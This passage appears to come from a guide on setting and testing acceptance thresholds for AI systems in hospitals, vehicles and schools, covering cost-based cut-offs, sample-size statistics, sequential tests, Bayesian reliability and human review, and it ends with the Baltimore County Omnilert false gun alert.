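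With these invented prices, the San Francisco data support a much lower cut-off than either 0.05 or 0.20. Reading the 11,287 images that scored 0.02 or less would cost $112,870. Radiologists found two cancers among them, worth $100,000 at $50,000 each, so reading these images would cost slightly more than it was worth. The next 12,759 images, which scored up to 0.03, would cost $127,590 to read, and radiologists found nine cancers among them, worth $450,000. The hospital should therefore set the cut-off at about 0.02, which would save 10% of its readings. One more cancer found in the lowest group would have made those images worth reading, though counting false recalls at $200 each would strengthen the case for skipping them.

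A hospital has to apply the rule to the images nearest the cut-off, because an average over everything below it is misleading. Radiologists found one cancer per 1,371 readings among all images that scored 0.05 or less, but one per 630 among those that scored between 0.04 and 0.05. At two minutes a reading, a hospital that sets the cut-off at 0.05 gives up one cancer diagnosis for every 21 hours of radiologists' time it saves on images between 0.04 and 0.05. For images just below 0.20, the figure is about eight hours.

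Bernstein and colleagues object that values such as Fan's 162 are hard to define and harder to justify, economically or ethically. They are right, but a hospital can't avoid the difficulty by refusing to state a value, because any cut-off implies one. A committee that has worked out the 21 hours or the eight can at least argue about whether the trade-off is acceptable.

### When the score is not a probability

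The cost rule requires the probability that a case is positive, but the system's score may not be that probability. Cancer appeared in about 0.24% of the images that Mirai scored between 0.04 and 0.05, so a hospital that read these scores as probabilities of 4% to 5% would overstate the risk about twentyfold. The hospital first has to calibrate the scores by using past cases to work out how often cases with a given score are positive. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of systems that can decline to answer, describes a 1970 version of the cost rule and warns that it is not appropriate when the confidence scores are estimates rather than exact probabilities.

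Yu and colleagues use software to predict whether water in the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. For illustration, they assign a penalty of 100 to a missed hot day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert's review. If the expert is always right, a day predicted to be safe goes to review when the chance of error exceeds 1%, but a day predicted to be hot goes to review only when that chance exceeds 33.3%. A single threshold for both predictions would therefore waste reviews or let through harmful misses.

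The team also built a second program to estimate how likely the first was to be wrong. It ranked the errors slightly better than the first program's own confidence did, but using it raised the cost from 0.416 to 0.567 a day and the share of days sent to the expert from 31% to 44%. The better ranking did not help because the decision depended on distinguishing risks just below 1% from risks just above it, and the team had only 1,195 days of data to learn from.

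In this study, sending the selected days to an expert raised overall accuracy only if the expert was right about more than roughly 93% of them. Below that, the software was more accurate on its own, although review could still save money by preventing the most expensive errors.

When Yu and colleagues tried the system at ten other river stations, a separate check flagged every case as too unlike the original data for the system's risk estimates to be trusted, and sent them all to the expert. In hospitals, the same result would mean that an expert reviews every case at each new site until there are enough local cases to set a cut-off.

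### A fixed figure, no worse than staff, or better than staff

Once the hospital has a cut-off, it has to decide how well the whole arrangement must perform before radiologists stop reading the cleared images. The simplest reduction threshold is a fixed figure, such as a sensitivity of at least 90%. Managers can understand it and apply it without measuring how well their staff perform.

Whether a system meets a fixed threshold depends heavily on how the study counts positive cases. Google's system found 54.1% of cancers when the British team followed women for 39 months and included cancers that emerged later, but 91.3% when the team counted only cancers found at screening. Both the system and the human readers would fail a 90% threshold on the first count, but the system would pass on the second.

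A fixed limit on the false omission rate has a similar weakness. Only 0.76% of the San Francisco cases were cancers, so a program that cleared everyone would meet a limit of 1%. The limit has to be well below the local prevalence to be useful. One way to choose a realistic figure is to start from the accuracy staff achieve. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* describes accuracy criteria based on published results for radiologists, whose sensitivity was 67% at the lower end of the estimated range.

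A hospital can also compare the system with its staff and require it to be worse by no more than a stated margin, a standard statisticians call non-inferiority. The margin is necessary because no study can prove that the system and the staff are exactly equal. A study produces a confidence interval, a range of differences that fit the data reasonably well, and the system passes only if even the worst difference in that range is within the margin. With a margin of five percentage points, the system passes if the range runs from 3 points worse to 4 points better. It fails if the range runs from 7 points worse to 12 points better, although it may well be better than the staff.

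The British study of Google's system set its margin at five points for both sensitivity and specificity. The paper describes this as strict by the standards of earlier breast screening research, but it would still have allowed considerable harm. The study included 2,001 cancers, of which the first human reader found 43.7%. A system five points worse would have found about 100 fewer. The first reader also raised false alarms for 4.8% of healthy women, and a five-point drop in specificity would have roughly doubled that, giving false alarms to about 5,700 more women. Google's system stayed well within both limits, but a hospital considering a five-point margin should first work out how many missed cancers and false alarms it would allow.

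The hospital should also still compare the system with staff whenever the system changes. If it compares each new version only with the previous one, and accepts any drop in sensitivity of less than five points, three updates could lower sensitivity by almost 15 points in total.

The comparison has to match the job the system will do. A system that replaces one of two readers affects patients only through the final decision, made after a further reader or panel has settled any disagreement. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* therefore applied its five-point margin to the final decision, and the arrangement with AI passed.

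The strictest option is to require the system to be better than staff, with the whole confidence interval showing an improvement. This makes sense when the hospital is adding the system to an existing team at extra cost, since there would be little reason to buy it otherwise. It makes less sense when the aim is to save staff time. In a test on old images, software that only removes cases can't increase sensitivity, so even an excellent system would fail a requirement for higher sensitivity.

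Fan and colleagues reanalysed an American study in which software would have removed 19.3% of mammograms from radiologists' reading. With the software, sensitivity fell from 90.6% to 90.1% and specificity rose from 93.5% to 94.2%. The combined score, using the weight of 162, was 0.850 without the software and 0.851 with it. A hospital that insisted on a proven improvement would reject this software, although its radiologists could have read nearly a fifth fewer mammograms with no clear loss of accuracy.

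A hospital can combine these standards. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, reported a higher cancer detection rate with AI and a recall rate that was no worse. For a system that takes over readings, a hospital could sensibly set a non-inferiority margin for misses overall and a fixed ceiling on the most harmful errors.

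### Separate limits for severe errors and for subgroups

A single sensitivity figure counts all misses equally. Software that finds 95% of fractures could still be dangerous if the other 5% included most of the broken necks. A hospital can use the cost rule to estimate how much stricter to be about such cases. If a particular kind of miss costs $500,000 instead of $50,000, the referral cut-off drops from one in 4,000 to one in 40,000. The hospital can use a separate cut-off only if the software scores that condition separately. If it doesn't, the hospital can still count those misses separately and limit how many it will accept.

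The British team did this kind of counting for breast cancer, classing invasive cancers and the most aggressive early ones as higher risk. Google's system found 55% of these, compared with 44% for the first human reader, so its better overall result did not come from finding mostly harmless disease.

Averages can also hide poor results for particular groups of patients or machines. Google's system recalled 10.9% of women screened on one newer model of scanner, compared with 6.3% on an older model from the same manufacturer. A hospital with only a few of the new scanners might not notice the difference in its overall recall rate.

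A limit for each group is hard to test. The British study applied its five-point margin to many subgroups, and two failed on sensitivity. In one, a band of neighbourhoods grouped by level of deprivation, the system's sensitivity was 7 points higher than the first reader's, but the uncertainty range ran from 10 points worse to 24 points better. The other group, women of mixed ethnicity, had only 21 cancers, and the system and the human reader agreed on nearly all of them. These results neither show nor rule out that the system is worse for these women. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates that a firm answer would require 150 to 200 cancers in each group.

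A hospital therefore has to plan for patient groups it will know too little about. It could keep full review for these groups while reducing checks for everyone else, but those patients would then get slower results or more false alarms. It could also combine its figures with other hospitals' figures. Treating "no significant difference" as a pass would be a mistake, because the smallest groups would then pass most easily.

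Some hospitals may also want a different cut-off for each group. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* tested this on 99,489 screening examinations in Norway, using software that scores risk from 1 to 10. Clearing every image with a score of 7 or less would have removed 70.8% of the readings and missed 21 of the 688 cancers found at screening. Raising the limit to 9 for women with the densest breasts would have removed another 1,268 readings and missed another two cancers. That is one missed cancer per 634 readings removed, almost the same rate as in the last group below the 0.05 cut-off in San Francisco.

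### Why the figure should be fixed before the data are seen

If a team sees its results before deciding how to judge accuracy, it can nearly always find a cut-off, subgroup or follow-up period that makes the system look good enough. This need not be dishonest. Choosing the cut-off with the best results and then reporting the system's accuracy on the same cases exaggerates it, because the choice partly reflects luck.

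Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured how much sensitivity is overstated when the cut-off is chosen from a small sample. They pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants and treated them as the full population, where the best cut-off was a score of 8, with a sensitivity of 80.4%. They then drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people each and used Youden's index to pick the best cut-off in each sample. The chosen cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21, and the samples overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points on average. With 1,000 people in each sample, the overstatement fell to 1.8 points. It almost disappeared when they used a score of 8 in every sample instead.

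An error of 6.4 points can change a decision. A hospital with a reduction threshold of 85% should reject a test whose true sensitivity is 80.4%, but a small study that chose its own cut-off would report almost 87% on average. The remedy is to choose the cut-off on one set of cases and test it on another. The British team did this in its study of past mammograms, choosing each service's cut-off on earlier images from women who did not appear in the test. A hospital that must reset its cut-off during silent running can do the same by starting a new count on the day of the change.

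Before that count starts, the hospital should write down the measure, the cut-off, the standard of comparison, the margin, the length of follow-up and the limits for severe errors and subgroups. It should also record what it will do if the result is unclear, since that is when people are most tempted to move the threshold.

The EU AI Act will require something similar of companies that supply high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, they must test a system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. They must also reduce the risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", but the article sets no figures, so suppliers decide how many misses to allow.

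## How many cases it takes to show that the threshold is met

A hospital that has written down its reduction threshold must decide how many cases to check before claiming that the threshold is met. Ten correct answers in a row are weak evidence, since a system that gets one case in ten wrong would get ten in a row right about a third of the time. The usual method is to calculate how often a system that narrowly misses the threshold would produce an equally good record by luck, and to keep checking cases until that chance is small.

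Call the system's error rate *p* and the number of cases *n*. The chance of a correct answer is 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided the cases are independent. By convention, people accept a 5% chance of being fooled:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It takes about 300 cases without an error to show that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

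The result holds "with 95% confidence", which means that if a system's error rate is 1% or more, a hospital using the rule would pass it at most one time in 20. The chance that a passing system has an error rate below 1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how good the system was likely to be before the test.

One error during the test raises the requirement considerably. The hospital now has to ask how often a bad system would make either no errors or one, so the equation becomes

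(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For an error rate of 1%, the answer is 473 cases. The table extends the calculation to three errors.

| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 773 | 7,752 |

The test in the top row needs the fewest cases, but good systems often fail it. A system with an error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. A system with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. If the hospital plans from the start to check 473 cases and allow one error, the 0.1% system's chance of passing rises to 92%. The extra 174 cases are probably worth checking, because failing a good system wastes the work that went into the test.

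The San Francisco mammograms show how to use the table. Suppose the limit is one cancer per 1,000 cleared women, or 0.1%. A cut-off of 0.02 would pass, because the 11,287 images that scored 0.02 or less included three cancers, and the table requires 7,752 cases when there are three errors. A cut-off of 0.05 would fail, because the 41,127 images that scored 0.05 or less included 49 cancers, a rate of 0.12%. More cases would not help unless the rate fell.

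### Sensitivity depends on the number of positive cases

Sensitivity is measured only on patients who have the disease. To show that a system finds more than 99% of cancers, a hospital needs to test it on about 300 women with cancer, and the system must miss none of them. At the San Francisco prevalence of 0.76%, the hospital would have to screen about 39,000 women to find that many. If the system missed one cancer, the hospital would have to screen about 62,000. A service that screens 10,000 women a year would need about four years if the system missed no cancers and more than six if it missed one.

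Few hospitals would ask for 99%, given how many cancers human readers miss. A threshold of 90% is more realistic, and with 200 cancers, a hospital could allow at most 12 misses and still claim a sensitivity above 90%. A system that really finds 95% of cancers would pass this test about 80% of the time. Collecting 200 cancers still means screening about 26,000 women.

Specificity is much quicker to measure than sensitivity because almost everyone screened is healthy. After screening 2,000 women, a hospital would have nearly 2,000 healthy cases but only about 15 cancers. Managers can easily mistake a reliable false-alarm rate for a reliable measure of overall accuracy.

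A collection of old positive cases, like the one in Greater Manchester, avoids the wait for new ones but leaves out cancers that nobody noticed at the time.

### Misses that nobody looks for

These calculations assume that someone establishes the right answer for every case counted. A hospital may check only the images its system flags, since those go to a radiologist anyway, but it then can't measure sensitivity, because any missed fractures are among the cleared images. In the invented hospital with 1,000 X-rays, the system flagged 180 images, of which 90 showed a fracture, and cleared 820, of which ten did. A radiologist who checked only the flagged images would record 90 fractures, 90 false alarms and no misses, so the system would appear to have found every fracture. She would also record no misses if the system had found only 50 of the 100 fractures. Checking another 10,000 flagged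 images would still not show her the system's sensitivity.

She needs to audit a random sample of the cleared images. If she reads 82 of the 820, she can expect to find one of the ten missed fractures, and she multiplies the number she finds by ten to estimate the total. But one fracture is too few for a reliable estimate, and there is a 35% chance that her sample contains none.

An audit that finds no errors may still show little about sensitivity where the disease is rare. Suppose two sites each check 300 cleared images and find nothing wrong, so each can claim a false omission rate below 1%. At one site, the system found 90 fractures and cleared 820 images. It could have missed about eight fractures, so its sensitivity is at least about 92%. At the other site, it found nine fractures and cleared 892 images. It could have missed about nine more, so its sensitivity could be as low as about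 50%.

The auditor also makes mistakes. If she catches only a share *c* of the system's misses, she needs about 3 ÷ (*p* × *c*) clean readings. In San Francisco, radiologists had found 30 (61%) of the 49 cancers among the images that scored 0.05 or less. At that rate, a hospital that relied on readings alone would need about 4,900 clean readings to show a false omission rate below 0.1%, compared with 2,995 for a perfect reader. Following patients for a year or more avoids part of this problem but delays the answer.

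### When 300 cases are worth fewer than 300

The formula multiplies by 1 − *p* once for every case, which is correct only if each case is an independent chance for the system to fail. Three views of the same ankle are not independent, because a system that misreads one will often misread the others. 300 images of 100 ankles may therefore be worth as few as 100 cases, and a record with no errors would then show an error rate below 3%, not 1%. A hospital should count patients instead of images, and spread the sample over different scanners, shifts and months.

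Assuming that tests are independent is most misleading when the record is long. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compared the confidence calculated under that assumption with the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's other beliefs. The two were close at first. As tests without failures accumulated, the first rose towards certainty, while the second could eventually fall. Confidence can fall after more successes because a very long run without failures is also what an assessor would see if the tests kept repeating one easy situation.

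Systems simple enough that they might contain no faults are an exception. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that, for a nuclear reactor's protection system that an assessor is 70% sure has no faults, tests without failures cannot undermine confidence, even if the tests are related.

An audit result may not hold if the mix of cases changes. The false omission rate rises with prevalence, so a clean audit at an ordinary hospital would not show that a trauma centre could meet the same limit. Similarly, a sample collected in summer may not represent winter, when more people slip on ice.

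Throwing away all the earlier evidence after every change would be wasteful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes that when driverless cars move to a new area, their safe operation in the old area should count at a reduced weight. If a hospital decided, for example, that an old case was worth a tenth of a new one, 1,000 clean old cases would replace 100 of the 299 it needed. The hospital would have to justify the weight it chose.

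A software update raises the question of whether cases from the earlier version still count. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts tests as support for a claim about reliability only if they use the same version of the software. Under that rule, a screening service that needs four years of cases and receives an update every year would never finish. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, allow older evidence to count if the developer can convincingly show that the change did not make the system less safe. This is hard to show because an update that repairs one fault can introduce another. A hospital could run both versions on the same stored images and have a radiologist read those on which they disagree. This takes far less time than starting again, but it covers only the kinds of image in the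 store.

### Why looking every week produces false passes

Results come in every week, and managers who want to free up radiologists will want to look at them. Looking does no harm by itself, but it becomes a problem if they stop the test at the first good result and continue it after every bad one.

Suppose a system's true error rate is exactly 1%, so it ought to fail, and the hospital passes it as soon as the running count satisfies any row of the table above. The system has a 5.0% chance of passing at 299 cases. If the hospital continues testing after an error, the cumulative chance of passing rises to 7.6% by 473 cases, 9.3% by 628 and 10.7% by 773. Each row limits false passes to 5% only if the hospital uses that row alone. If the hospital kept testing indefinitely, a system exactly at the limit would be certain to pass eventually.

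In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that people can check after every case. The hospital chooses an error rate it would reject, say 1%, and one it would accept, say 0.2%. It keeps a score that starts at 1. After each case, it multiplies the score by the probability of that outcome at an error rate of 0.2%, divided by its probability at 1%. A correct answer has a probability of 99.8% at the lower error rate and 99% at the higher one, so the hospital multiplies the score by about 1.008. An error is one-fifth as likely at the lower rate, so the hospital divides the score by five. The hospital passes the system if the score reaches 20 and fails it if the score drops to 0.1.

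A system that makes no errors passes after 373 cases. One error adds about 200 cases, and two errors within the first 115 cases fail the system immediately. If its true error rate lies between 0.2% and 1%, the test may run for a long time without a result, so the hospital should also set a maximum number of cases and fail the system if it reaches that number without passing.

The test works because the score does not rise on average when the true error rate is 1%. The score goes up slightly in 99% of cases and falls to a fifth of its value in 1%, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. Similarly, a gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and cannot borrow has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, however long he plays. A system with a 1% error rate therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, even if somebody looks at the score after every case. Allowing the hospital to look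 this often adds 74 cases to the test when there are no errors.

Statisticians now have a large family of tests with the same property, which they call anytime-valid. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) defines such a test as one whose chance of ever wrongly rejecting its starting assumption stays below a chosen limit, however much data is collected. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) applies the idea to models that predict which borrowers will default. Its test takes the number of defaults each month as given and checks whether differences in the model's scores still match differences in risk, so a recession that raises defaults for all borrowers should not count against the model.

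Delayed results complicate a running count. Six months into a mammography trial, most of the cancers the system missed have not yet been found, so it appears to have missed fewer than it has. A hospital has to leave each woman out of the count until her follow-up is complete. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) lists newer methods that work with few confirmed answers, or that use a second model to estimate the first one's errors. If a hospital uses a second model, it needs to test that model's accuracy too. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that anytime-valid methods suit continuous monitoring, but that nobody had applied them to judging whether an organisation has enough evidence to govern its systems.

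The limit on false alarms in these tests holds only if the data meet the tests' assumptions. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tried an anytime-valid monitor on five streams of real forecasts. Its alarms were supposed to trigger corrections, but it kept raising them. They concluded that the cause was a dependence between successive scores, not the monitor's design, so the limit, though mathematically correct, did not apply. They recommend that, before trusting such a monitor's alarms, users test it on data in which nothing has changed. A hospital could do this with old cases.

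### Failures too rare to test for

The rule of three requires an impractical amount of testing when the acceptable failure rate is very low. To demonstrate the driver-assistance architect's target of one failure in 100 million hours, 1,000 cars would have to drive non-stop for 34 years without a failure or a software update.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the difficulty in terms of what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

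*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the formula gives an even chance of another 1,000 hours without one, and a 95% chance of another 53. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, an observer would first have to watch the system run that long without failing, which would take about 114,000 years.

A developer's good reputation adds only limited support for a claim of one failure in a billion hours. If a company's last ten products all met their targets and nothing else is known, then by the same kind of reasoning the chance that the next one will do so is 11 in 12. The remaining 8% chance that it falls short is far too much doubt for such a claim.

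Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the need for long testing either, because the frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, total testing time after 40 failures and repairs was 22 times the average time the system could then be expected to run before failing. After 130, the ratio was 70. They also cite a study of large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

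In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies. One failure is too few to distinguish a good system from one ten times worse, and waiting for three would take 342 years.

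Adding a backup may make a system more reliable, but testing can't easily show by how much. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are unrelated, both should fail together only once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that if the true rate of joint failures were once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal one. They cite an experiment in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated.

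A reviewer who checks a system's output is also a kind of backup, and the San Francisco data show the same pattern. Radiologists missed 37% of the cancers to which the software gave a score of 0.20 or less, but 10% of the others. A hospital that multiplied the software's miss rate by the radiologists' overall miss rate of 17% would expect 38 cancers to be missed by both, but 82 were.

Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing can be feasible for systems that receive cases slowly in service but can process test cases quickly. If a system handles one input a day in service and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, even their flight-system target would take little more than a year to test. Image-reading software is much closer to this than a car is, because it can process a large archive overnight. The limit is then the number of archived images for which somebody has established the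 right answer.

Engineers can also design a plant or vehicle so that no single program has to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines that barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. The plant needed separate safety systems to reach the required level of safety.

### Building confidence from early operation

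Before a car goes on the road, its developers have inspected the design, run simulations and driven it on closed tracks. Bayesian inference combines such prior evidence with the results of operation. The assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as the system runs. The starting probabilities are the weak point, because few assessors could justify a precise one for every possible rate, and a convenient guess can determine the answer.

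Conservative Bayesian inference requires less of assessors. They state only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that this system has no dangerous faults", and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. Small doubts can therefore have large effects. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) gave the example of an assessor who is 90% sure of a claim that a system fails once in ten million missions. If the failure rate could be as high as one in 100 when the claim is wrong, the worst-case chance of failure on a mission is about one in 1,000, or 10,000 times the claimed rate.

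Bishop and colleagues apply the method to the modest question of how long a system can keep running before the chance of an accident becomes unacceptable. Imagine 100 designs, of which 90 have no dangerous faults and ten do. After a year of operation without an accident, the assessor wants to know about the next five years. A very dangerous fault would probably have caused an accident already, and a very mild one probably won't cause one in the next five years. The worst case is a fault in between, where about seven of the ten faulty designs survive the first year but only about one survives all six. Of the 97 designs that survive the first year, 91 then survive the next five, so the assessor can be about 94% confident of five more years without an accident.

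The next table shows how far into the future 95% confidence extends after one accident-free year. The last column is for a fleet that grows by the same number of vehicles each month, and so drives more in each future month than it did in any past month.

| Prior confidence that there are no dangerous faults | Further time, fleet of constant size | Further time, steadily growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
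| 95% | 100 years | 9 years |
| 92% | 5 years | 17 months |
| 82% | 1 year | 5 months |
| 50% | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 7% | 2 weeks | 1 week |

The top row depends almost entirely on prior belief, since an assessor who wants 95% confidence for a century has to start with nearly that much. The middle rows are more useful. An assessor who is 82% sure at the start can justify a second year, and if that year also passes without an accident, the record supports two more. Early operation thus provides some of the evidence for continuing, while the chance of an accident in each period stays within a limit chosen in advance.

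The method can also show when a company is expanding too fast. In one example, five vehicles run for two years without an accident, and the company then adds ten vehicles a month. With 92% prior confidence, the period the company can be 95% sure about drops from ten years to ten months, because the larger fleet will do the same amount of driving much sooner. Adding only three vehicles a month for the first year keeps that period above 15 months.

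The result depends on the prior confidence, and Bishop and colleagues give reasons to be wary of it. Experts had carefully checked both the early Space Shuttle software, which had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. A high probability of no dangerous faults is plausible for something simple, such as a separate device that brakes when a laser sensor detects an obstacle, but not for the machine-learning software that drives a car through a city. For such software, an assessor can start instead from confidence that the accident rate is below some very small figure, but this works only for short periods of operation unless further evidence keeps improving the figure.

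One accident also reduces the calculated confidence to zero, because it proves that the system has a dangerous fault. This is sensible in the first few months, but later it becomes a defect in the method, since even an acceptably safe fleet will have an accident if it drives far enough. Bishop and colleagues had not yet extended the method to cover that later stage.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) called justifying strong enough prior beliefs for driverless cars "an unsolved problem". More recent work has mostly looked for ways to use additional evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for using safe operation before an update as evidence about the updated system. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates failure probabilities separately for different driving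 situations, but still treats proving safety from mileage alone as infeasible.

A hospital can't use the zero-fault version of this method for ordinary misses and has to count cases instead, because its fracture program misses fractures every month and so clearly has faults. It could use that version for a simple component that should never fail, such as the code that attaches each result to the right patient's record.

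## Deciding who checks, what they check and how many are needed

A hospital that knows how many cases it must check still has to decide who will check them and whether patients wait in the meantime. The table lists five common arrangements, which a site can combine.

| Arrangement | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer approves each output before it takes effect | Errors are serious or hard to undo, and the case can wait | Every case costs time and money |
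| A monitor watches the system live and can intervene | The system acts continuously and can't wait for approval | The monitor may have only seconds to act |
| A reviewer reads only the cases that the system refers | There are many cases, and the scores separate risky ones from safe ones | Nobody sees a miss that scored as safe |
| A reviewer reads an audit sample afterwards | Someone can still correct most errors, or the site needs to measure its misses | The check may come too late for the patient |
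| One remote monitor looks after many units | Units seldom need help and can wait for it safely | Several units may need help at once |

The time available rules out some of these options. Nobody can approve a car's decision to brake while a child is running into the road, so the car needs someone monitoring it. If that person couldn't react in time either, the car needs an automatic safeguard or should stay off that road.

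Checking can wait if someone can still undo the error. A clinic that overlooked a broken wrist can phone the patient the next morning and put it in a cast, but a surgeon can't restore a healthy kidney removed by mistake. Often an error can be corrected only for a limited time. If a missed fracture does lasting harm after ten days, a monthly audit will measure the misses but come too late for most of the patients sampled.

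How much checking is worthwhile depends on the severity of errors and the number of cases. Software that plans radiotherapy for 15 patients a day suits approval, because an overdose is dangerous and irreversible, and a physicist can check 15 plans. Software that sorts 20,000 appointment letters a day suits an audit sample. Chest X-rays fall in between. There are too many to check each one easily, but some misses are serious, so a hospital might combine referral with an audit sample of the rest.

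A remote monitor can handle fewer units than simple division suggests. Suppose each robot in a delivery fleet gets stuck about once an hour, and a monitor needs two minutes to free it. Division gives 30 robots per monitor. But robots get stuck at random times, so some have to wait while the monitor helps another. The average wait, by the standard queueing formula, is about one minute with 10 robots, four minutes with 20 and ten minutes with 25. If two monitors share 20 robots, the average wait falls to about 15 seconds, because a robot waits only when both are busy. The formula doesn't apply when a network fault stops the whole fleet at once, which robotaxi companies also have to plan for.

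Official guidance lets each organisation decide how people will oversee its AI, but the decision should be explicit. *Statement 10* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, published by the Digital Transformation Agency, has agencies identify the situations a person must supervise, those the system must pass to a person for approval, and those in which a person takes control. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* recommends doing this separately for each system, even when two are technically similar, because their uses and possible harms may differ.

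### The Baltimore County gun alert

Weapon detection in schools fits none of the five arrangements well. Missing a gun could lead to deaths, as could sending armed police to an unarmed teenager, and staff have only minutes to decide.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting for a lift home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had a bag of Doritos. Omnilert, a commercial system that searches the school's camera images for guns, flagged him.

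The district's procedure required approval before anyone called the police. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that trained staff in the district's safety office review each alert, either validate or cancel it, and notify the police only if they validate it. Other administrators and staff receive the alerts and cancellations only for awareness.

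Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, the district's head of school safety, its safety manager and a police official who worked on school safety had reviewed the alert and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the same alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local precinct. The first officer from the precinct arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

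In WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen said about eight police cars then pulled up, and officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. They found no weapon. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places the cancellation after the search, but the official timeline puts it 17 minutes before the police arrived.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why the principal had acted on a cancelled alert. According to The Banner's *IG says no bias found*, 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police. The principal opened it in a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. Investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the cancellation text. The principal tried to contact the safety staff and noticed the cancellation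 only after speaking to police, who said officers had already cleared the school grounds.

The reviewers made the right decision within two minutes, but it didn't control what happened next. The district needed their approval before it called the police, but it had sent the unapproved picture to people who could call the police themselves. Approval before an output takes effect works only if nobody who can act on the output receives it first, or if everyone who does knows they must wait.

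Four students the police detained have since sued the district, the county, Omnilert and others. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports their allegation that Omnilert's staff approved the picture first, and that the district had set the system to notify administrators and police after that approval. The company told CBS News that the picture closely resembled a gun and that it verified and forwarded the alert within seconds. The students also allege that the officers who came had the picture but did not look at it properly before drawing their guns. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

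Omnilert passes on anything that might be a gun because it considers missing a real one worse than raising a false alarm. That is sensible for a first check if a second check follows and everybody knows how often the first one is wrong. The Banner reported the inspector general's finding that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports the lawsuit's claim that more than 99% were false positives. These claims differ slightly, since an alert can be correct and need no police response, for example if a camera films an officer's own gun. On either figure, an unreviewed alert was weak evidence that a student was armed, and the principal needed to know that.

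The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same information, and hold training twice a year. Reducing the number of recipients looks the most dependable of these, because it doesn't rely on a principal remembering a procedure in a frightening moment. But if the gun is real and the reviewers are slow, staff at the school won't be warned in time. The district could hold each alert for the reviewers and release it to the school automatically if nobody responds within a minute or two.

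Dmitry Sokolowski, the founder of another supplier, VOLT AI, thinks his system would have prevented the Kenwood incident. He says in The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools* that a person confirms each threat before the school or an emergency dispatcher is told. But if Omnilert's staff had also confirmed the Kenwood alert, a check by the supplier would not be enough. The school still has to decide who may act on a confirmed alert and how to tell them if it is later cancelled.

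### Who holds each role, and who may stop the system

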